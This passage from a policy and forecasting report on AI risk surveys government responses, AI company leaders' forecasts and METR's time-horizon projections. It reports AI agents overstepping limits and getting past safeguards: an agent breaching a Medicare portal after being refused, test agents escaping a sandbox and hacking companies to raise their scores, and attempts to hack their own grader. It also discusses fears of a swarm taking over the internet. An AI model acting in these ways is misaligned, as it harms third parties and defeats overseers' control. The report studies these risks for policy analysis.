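Australia's policy changed more than Canada's, because of an incident rather than a warning. In April 2026, ministers still treated existing laws as the foundation for dealing with AI (Australian Government, 2026, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response*). On 25 August, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised national standards but also said he wanted to attract frontier AI companies and large data centres for training models, while keeping public consent (MLex, 2026, *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license*).

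On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and took statistics that were not public. According to Pearlman (2026) in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Prime Minister Albanese made it public about two weeks later, while he was in New York for the UN General Assembly.

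The breach did not involve anyone's medical records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the files as aggregated statistics and the impact as "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He also insisted that the system had not "in any way" been compromised, although the portal had just given an outsider non-public files. In a Lowy Institute poll in June, before the breach became public, 64% of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

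On 10 November, Albanese announced a regulator and compulsory standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia. Companies would have to accept independent evaluation by the government's AI Safety Institute, keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

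Albanese also accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, though some ask the government only to "consider" a change. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the most interesting one, a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. A company would commit the offence if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Criminal law usually requires a person who meant to do wrong or knew about it, and there may be no such person when an agent breaks into a website by itself. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, did not want anyone to be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Whether OpenAI broke any existing law is unclear, and Albanese avoided the question.

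Officially, the Australian government treats the breach mostly as a security failure rather than a sign of losing control. Ministers commissioned a review of "AI-driven" cyber incidents, and Marles used its findings to praise the country's cyber defences. But Albanese's account of the breach, which Pearlman quotes, is about control. He said an agent was "essentially being told 'no'" and "found a way to circumvent some of the barriers", though he added that it had not been malicious.

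In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, had already used the term "goal misalignment" for an incident in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes too early and removed another customer from a waiting list. The new standards reflect that view, because they would require companies to report "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with their intentions, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). This requirement suggests that the government attributes the breach to more than a badly secured website.

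Neither the gym assistant nor the Medicare agent showed that it could resist correction, so these cases provide little evidence about superintelligence. A duty to report quickly would have shortened the wait between OpenAI's discovery in August and its message in September, but it wouldn't have helped in the weeks before August, when OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the break-in. For that period, a useful rule would have required developers to monitor their agents closely enough to catch a break-in when it happened.

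The EU already imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable models, while Australia, which Albanese calls a "first mover", has yet to set its penalties or pass the legislation. Australia also has limited leverage, because a company could leave a market of 28 million people, and an agent running abroad can reach an Australian website even if its developer does no business in the country.

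### India and France

India has acknowledged the control problem at other countries' summits. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists it among the signatories of the 2024 Seoul statement. But the declaration from the summit India later hosted in New Delhi did not mention the problem.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi noted that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, and replied that only humans hold the key to their shared future. His reply was more about responsibility than risk, and it did not address what should happen if the machines stop obeying. In guidelines published that November, India's technology ministry adopted "innovation over restraint" as a principle and saw no current need for a separate AI law.

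India's priorities are computing power, skills and wider use of AI. A country that is still trying to get access to the technology has grounds to fear that safety rules written by richer countries would shut it out. Stubb and Støre tried to address that fear by calling for oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", but India was not among the first signatories. Indian officials have not taken a public position on whether superintelligence is possible or how far off it might be.

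France, by contrast, left loss of control out of the 2025 Paris summit's text. It also did not sign the September 2026 call at its launch, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported. At the General Assembly that week, President Emmanuel Macron said he wanted every region to develop its own computing power and language models, and to be able to audit the systems it uses "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". He also said that France intended to take part in the race to build frontier models.

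Seven weeks after the September call, Macron launched his own. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the original signatories of 9 November as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society representatives. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". France was now addressing a subject it had omitted 21 months earlier.

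OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Call, but the first list of signatories did not include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese company. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the agreement is too weak. CeSIA has a point, because the signatories promised strict compliance only with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. The most important of these authorities for OpenAI and Anthropic is the US government. If an authority has no such standards, the companies have nothing to comply with.

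The published texts of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ slightly. In the Élysée's version, the signatories want urgent results in "verification" as well as transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The version on the Canadian prime minister's website omits "verification" from the same sentence. Verification would let one party to an agreement check whether another was keeping it, so it may be the hardest of the four to agree on.

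### The United Nations and The Elders

The UN already has a panel like the one von der Leyen proposed in 2023. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not government delegates, and produce an annual summary report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss AI, including the panel's findings. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

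Von der Leyen had cited the risk of extinction to justify her proposal. The Assembly's resolution does not mention extinction, existential risk or superintelligence. The panel must assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, a mandate broad enough to cover loss of control if its members choose to study it. The Dialogue's agenda includes safe and trustworthy AI and human oversight, alongside human rights and the shortage of skills and computing power in poorer countries. Neither body can make rules for states or companies, and both are limited to non-military uses, so they can't examine what might happen if armed forces gave weapons to a system that people could not control.

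António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants more than this. At the General Assembly, he asked for an international framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). At the same session, Trump dismissed any international system for controlling AI as a "globalist scheme". His government had voted in February against appointing the panel's members. The UN can publish assessments over American objections, but an oversight body that could not inspect American companies would miss most of the leading models.

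The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN for pacing and coordination but said the situation was urgent and required "practical solutions" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

Six months before the General Assembly met, some former leaders had asked governments to act, for mostly different reasons. On 27 March 2026, The Elders, a group of retired statesmen and stateswomen that Nelson Mandela founded, published a declaration with 16 signatories, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). They called the gap in governance a growing crisis and identified three urgent areas: peace and security, human rights and the rule of law, and the environment. They warned that biological, chemical and nuclear risks "could be catastrophic", but did not mention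 extinction, superintelligence or loss of control.

The declaration leaves out superintelligence, although Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi all signed it and had all signed the extinction statement in 2023. The other signatories included Kate Crawford and Lucy Suchman, scholars who study AI's effects on society and are known for criticising claims about machine intelligence. The declaration probably covers only what the whole group could agree on, but it shows that people who disagree about superintelligence can support regulation together. The signatories also rejected the claim that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety, which directly challenges the American case for racing China.

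The EU is the only one of the five governments that has attached a date to its view of AI. The others' not giving a date doesn't necessarily mean they think the danger is distant. A minister who names a year invites the kind of letter that von der Leyen received, and governments can justify testing or incident reporting without naming a year.

| Government | Stated view of the risk | Stated view of its date | Main present concern |
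|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Von der Leyen cited the extinction warning in 2023 and called for human control in 2026 | AI would "approach human reasoning" in 2026; no date for superintelligence | Keeping up with the technology through investment |
| Canada | "Real concerns", but no direct answer on existential risk | None | Privacy, research on safe AI and economic benefits |
| Australia | Agents can get around barriers; serious, though the harm so far is minor | None | Unreported incidents and cyberattacks, while attracting investment |
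| India | Accepted control problems in 2023 and 2024; silent on them at its own summit | None | Access to computing power, skills and growth |
| France | Loss of control is a risk to evaluate and manage | None | Its own models and computing power, and the ability to audit others' |

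## What do the heads of AI companies believe, and how far can they be relied on?

Company heads give dates and odds much more freely than ministers do. They see models that nobody outside their firms has used, but they could gain or lose fortunes depending on what the public believes about those models.

### Dates, and what they are dates for

For a long time, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI five to ten years away. He shortened that to three to five years at the start of 2026, and to two to three in October, according to Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*. His bar for AGI is unusually high. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a Chinese article on his *Wall Street Journal* interview, describes his "Einstein test", in which an AI given only the science known before 1901 must work out by itself what Einstein published in 1905, including special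 relativity. The median person would fail this test, so two to three years is a bolder forecast from Hassabis than from someone who uses Genewein and colleagues' definition of AGI.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", which he pictures as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he considered it likely if scaling (training models with ever more computing power and data) kept working for another year or two. He had given 2026 only as the earliest date, so the later estimate delays his forecast without clearly refuting it. In a January 2026 essay, he gave a date that matters more for loss of control, writing in a passage Lockwood quotes that AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from building its own next generation. Kahn (2026),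 in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended that essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

Elon Musk's record is worse. In April 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human in 2025, or at least within two years. By January 2026 he had moved the date to the end of 2026 or 2027.

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is March 2030. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic who left Meta in late 2025 to found a start-up, replied that this matched his own estimate of "several years if not a decade" for human-level AI. Their estimates were therefore fairly close, at least that autumn. LeCun dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialised, and he co-wrote the paper that proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence"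 instead.

Altman has since become more excited and less precise. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, notes that Altman could not make a confident prediction even about 2029, and that there is no agreed threshold for the singularity. Without a threshold, no event could show that such a forecast was wrong.

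The other three have mostly given dates for something other than superintelligence, or no date at all. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight", without naming a year. He wants "personal superintelligence", an assistant that helps each user pursue their own goals. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI, calls his aim "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays within limits and serves people. According to a *Fortune* headline printed beside Kahn's article, Suleyman predicted that AI would automate all white-collar work within 18 months, which is a forecast about jobs. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in March 2024 that AGI would arrive within five years if it meant AI that could do well on any test people could devise.

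### The size of the danger

Musk's estimate of the chance of doom has hovered between 10% and 20%, and Amodei's between 10% and 25%, according to Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*. Amodei gave his range in 2023 for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which includes outcomes short of extinction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now argues that it is a mistake to imagine AI as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the odds. They can, but a forecaster can still estimate how well they will choose. Readers can't tell from the November essay whether Amodei's own estimate has gone up or down.

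Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When an interviewer asked him in September 2026 about a 10% chance of extinction, he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, but called the risk "unacceptable", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). His views on policy have changed more than his view of the danger. He called for licensing at a Senate hearing in 2023, but told another in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In December 2026 he wanted limits on recursive self-improvement because his confidence that nothing would go wrong for people was "not super-high".

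Hassabis signed the extinction statement in 2023 and has called the risk non-zero, but won't give a figure. Suleyman told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that talk of existential risk was "a completely bonkers distraction", though he did not want AI rewriting its own code without oversight. By December 2025 he was promising that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape its makers' control. LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the threat was "complete B.S.".

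| Leader | Date given, and when | What it is a date for | Size of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A year or two (June 2026) | "Powerful AI" | 10–25% in 2023; now rejects a fixed figure |
| Altman | "On the eve" (December 2026) | The singularity | No figure, but "unacceptable" |
| Hassabis | Two to three years (October 2026) | AGI, judged by the Einstein test | Non-zero; no figure |
| Musk | End of 2026 or 2027 (January 2026) | AI smarter than any human | 10–20% |
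| Zuckerberg | "In sight" (July 2025) | Superintelligence | No figure; trusts market pressure |
| Suleyman | 18 months (early 2026) | Automation of white-collar work | No figure; would stop a system that might escape |
| Huang | Five years (March 2024) | Doing well on any human test | No figure; thinks companies can cope |
| LeCun | "Several years if not a decade" (2024) | Human-level AI | Effectively zero |

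### From the July letter to Amodei's call

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it made OpenAI pause its training (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

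A week later, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his predecessor, Ilya Sutskever, also signed. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

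*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes an open letter requesting tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary", not an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but in a text reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), it said it expected the need to arise "at some point in the future". By 6 September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) was quoting Pachocki's view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly scaling at top speed "for much longer".

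Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days afterwards. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10%, and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AJ Bell). Coxon warned about this decade but gave no probability, so his warning is compatible with Hubinger's estimate. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, or a little over 4% by the end of 2030.

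Amodei's call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), followed on 12 September and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted as a swarm, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

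In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Researchers can learn more from how current models misbehave, so he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Training would continue, but companies would take time to make models safe and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan begins with independent evaluators working inside each company, a step Anthropic accepted at once. It then requires coordination among companies in democracies, and finally with authoritarian governments.

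The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Altman and Musk quickly agreed with the call for a slowdown, and Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) also counts Hassabis as a backer. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Supporting a slower pace did not always mean supporting a law. In October Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that regulating something nobody fully understood would almost certainly produce the wrong rules, which would do more harm than having none (程).

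Zuckerberg and Huang objected within days. Huang said companies should pause if they find a product unsafe but otherwise "run as fast as they can". Zuckerberg argued that developers already have every reason to build obedient agents, because nobody wants one that ignores instructions. He also said Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, without asking rivals to do the same (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

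Market pressure probably improves how agents treat their users, but it does much less for everyone else. Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's test, was not a customer and could not take its business elsewhere. The agents also did their damage before release, when there were no customers. And a model that misbehaved only when nobody was watching would still sell well.

### Who gains from the warnings, and who from the denials?

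Critics say the warnings are advertising, because a company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extremely powerful. The timing looked suspicious because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

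The theory explains some of the tone of the warnings but not much of their content. A company is unlikely to advertise that it has no plan for controlling its future product. Altman told Shontell that a share sale would be "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and put OpenAI's off until 2027, though the company may have had other reasons to delay. The worry also predates the companies' commercial success. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, observes that Altman and Amodei were voicing it in the 2010s, whether or not business has compromised them since. Zuckerberg has no such record, and in 2017 he called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible".

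There is more evidence for the charge that the companies want rules to shut out rivals. Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If all the companies slow down together, the leader keeps its lead. Anthropic also did not sign an industry letter defending open-weight models, which undercut its prices. It called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", the practice of training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. Willison quotes Anthropic's denial that it ever advocated banning open weights.

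But Altman and Musk also backed the call, and a rule that froze the companies' current ranking would hurt them. Embedded evaluators would burden Anthropic first, since it was the first to volunteer. The charge is a reason to examine each proposed rule and to be suspicious of any that only a giant company could afford, even if the danger is real. But the fact that someone profits from a danger doesn't show that the danger is false.

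Denials can be just as profitable, and none of the eight is disinterested. Critics say a slowdown in training would leave Huang with unsold chips. The loss might be smaller than they suggest. Amodei told the same conference that companies were using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the value of existing AI, and firms would need chips to exploit the rest even if training stopped. Zuckerberg had launched Muse that month. LeCun's start-up is betting that current language models are a dead end, so he gains if investors stop believing in them.

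Better evidence comes from people who had less to gain. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him about $1.7 million in shares, as *The New York Times* reported that June. OpenAI later dropped the threat to his shares. Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world two months before it listed. He said, "This is not a marketing stunt," and his resignation supports that claim. The July signatories provide weaker evidence, because an employee risks little by signing alongside the chief executive. One sympathiser who missed the petition while on vacation blamed the rush on market competition and the companies' need to pay off their debts (*We Should Slow Down*, 2026). That account is somewhat more credible because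 an employer would not want to hear it.

This testimony is strong evidence that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't show that the fear is accurate. Many of these people have worked together and read the same arguments, so a thousand signatures represent far fewer than a thousand independent opinions. Anthropic in particular attracts people who are already worried. Amodei writes that many of its recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for, and someone who leads alignment science there probably took the danger seriously before arriving. Hubinger's 10% estimate is sincere, but it comes from a group whose members joined partly because they already thought the risk was high.

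### The statement calling Anthropic unsafe

Some people who share Anthropic's fears think the company is adding to the danger. On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI developed faster, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

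Amodei defends racing by arguing that a careful company in the lead can get others to adopt better practices. He says recruits tell the firms they turn down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and those firms then start copying it. He admits in the same November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and that AI can be built safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

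The companies face what Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* calls a prisoner's dilemma: everyone is safer if all the companies slow down, but one that slows down alone falls behind. A developer could therefore sincerely fear the race and still take part in it. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had halted some development over safety concerns that summer, and both resumed once they had new safeguards, so at least short pauses are feasible.

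The promise to stop is harder to believe. Anthropic would be judging its own safety while its investors waited, and it had already withdrawn one set of promises to pause nine months earlier. Embedded evaluators would help if they could publish what they found. On present evidence, the signatories are right that racing contradicts the warnings in practice, but that is a finding about Anthropic's conduct. If anything, that conduct strengthens Amodei's argument for outside control, because the company keeps building something it considers this dangerous.

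### What insiders know, and what they don't

Insiders know what their unreleased models can do, often weeks or months before anyone else. They also know how much of the research those models carry out, and they hear about accidents before the victims do. When Amodei wrote that progress had sped up since the summer, he was describing something that outsiders mostly could not see. Only a company can provide a figure like the one Anthropic later gave for the share of its research that AI leads. Insiders also watch models at work all day, which is how Anthropic came to observe that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting round restrictions "nobody thought to write down".

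Their predictions about what AI will do over the next year or so therefore deserve a lot of weight, particularly when outsiders can later check them. Amodei's fear about the botnet is a good example, because it should be clear by September 2027 whether models have that ability, even if no swarm ever uses it.

The advantage of inside access shrinks as forecasts reach further ahead. Nobody has run a superintelligence, so nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI has observed whether one would resist correction, and Hubinger's 10% and LeCun's zero are judgements made without that evidence. People with access to this year's model cannot tell from it whether chips, electricity or new ideas will run short in 2029, or how Congress and Beijing will respond. Altman has as much inside information as anyone, but he told his December interviewers that it was hard to have "a strong intuition" about what models much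 smarter than people could do or how quickly.

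## Why do some forecasters expect superintelligence within a few years?

Altman's difficulty is everyone's, since nobody has yet observed a superintelligence. People who publish aggressive timelines, which put superintelligence or the automation of AI research within about five years, try to replace intuition with a calculation in three steps:

1. Measure how fast AI is improving and extend the trend.
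2. Decide at what point on that trend AI could do AI research by itself.
3. Estimate how much automated research would speed up further progress.

Forecasters have a lot of data about the trend and very little about what would happen after AI took over the research.

### Extending the trend

Forecasters who expect superintelligence within a few years usually start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure because it is hard to tell from ordinary benchmark scores what a model can do in practice.

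METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

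p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, s is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half. Requiring a higher success rate gives a shorter horizon. If s is 1, for example, the model succeeds 80% of the time only when t is a quarter of h.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. It is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

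In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, or nearly three and a half working days, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would reach a working month of 167 hours after 2.6 doublings, or about nine months, and a working year of 2,000 hours after 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months.

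| Horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 9 to 10 months, about September 2027 | 18 months, about mid-2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months, about autumn 2028 | 43 months, about mid-2030 |

Seven months was METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time, covering 2019 to early 2025.

An error in today's time horizon affects the forecast much less than an error in the growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size is 1.2 doublings, which would move the projected date of a working-year time horizon by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of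 the analysis.

The growth rate has changed before, however. The time horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is roughly 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. At that rate it would reach a working year in another 26 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and could not keep doing so once it took up a large part of their computing budgets. By November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared. AISI's figures for cyber tasks also show rapid growth.

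Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that took people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but it does little to explain the recent pace, because the leading models already had time horizons above 30 minutes by March 2025.

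There is little data on long tasks. In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had measured human times for only five of them (METR, 2026). The old set of tasks became unreliable above 16 hours, so METR added harder ones for November. Most of the human times in the new set are also estimates, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

Some forecasters think a steady doubling time is too cautious. A person who can manage a six-month project can probably manage a year-long one, so later doublings might require less new skill than earlier ones. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a working year in 17 months instead of 22, and would pass every finite length within 36 months. But METR found that a constant doubling time fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity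 in a finite time.

Extending the trend to 2028 assumes that computing power, data and research effort will keep growing fast enough to sustain it, and that year-long tasks are difficult in much the same way as day-long ones. The most doubtful assumption is that success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. Those tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can check the answers to most of them. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Faisal reports that when METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, although the best had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline" in a year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the gap between performance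 on such tasks and on real work is enormous.

### From long tasks to automated research

Even a perfect forecast of time horizons would not give a date for automated research, because nobody knows what horizon a machine researcher needs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, uses milestones that mostly depend on what an AI company would be willing to give up:

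- An Automated Coder exists when the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. Superintelligence is a considerably higher bar, because it has to be much better than those experts.

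In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in August that they could not tell whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They preferred a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They subtract one from the uplift, since an uplift of one means no help, and extrapolate how fast the remainder doubles. If AI made programmers 1.5 times as fast today and the excess of 0.5 doubled every six months (invented figures), programmers would be twice as fast as they would be without AI after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after 18 months. The forecaster still has to choose the uplift at which human programmers become unnecessary.

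In November the group got much more direct evidence. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR used an index that combines the results of many tests, most of which have checkable answers. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on this index. From October 2025 they gained about 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, its estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

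METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. The extra speed is 0.9 times the earlier pace, and AI's share of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. The same guess gives 1.08 times for METR's lowest estimate, which is hardly an acceleration, and 2.5 times for its highest.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. The removed evidence includes support for METR's view that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models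 are included. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace.

METR is independent of Anthropic and saw the original data, so its judgement is worth more than a company's announcement. But the 80% is a guess, and almost every revised forecast of that month depended on it or on Anthropic's own figures. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used several methods to forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher:

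| What the forecasters extended | Resulting date |
|---|---|
| "Research taste", or skill at choosing worthwhile experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Amounts of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up gained per point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

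The five dates are close together, but they aren't independent. If METR overestimated the acceleration, or Anthropic's staff overestimated how much AI helps them, several of the dates would move later. The February date also moved later when the forecasters kept only runs that also matched a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because most of those runs grow more slowly.

### How automated research could speed itself up

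The last step is to estimate what happens after AI takes over. A simplified version of the models economists use for research shows what the answer depends on. Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning the algorithms and training methods. Research effort E combines labour L with the computing power C available for experiments:

E = Lᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ

The number a, between 0 and 1, is how much labour matters compared with computing power. The growth rate of software, g, depends on that effort and on how hard new ideas are to find:

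g = k × E / Sᵇ

Here k is a constant, and b is how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. If b is zero, the hundredth improvement is as easy as the first.

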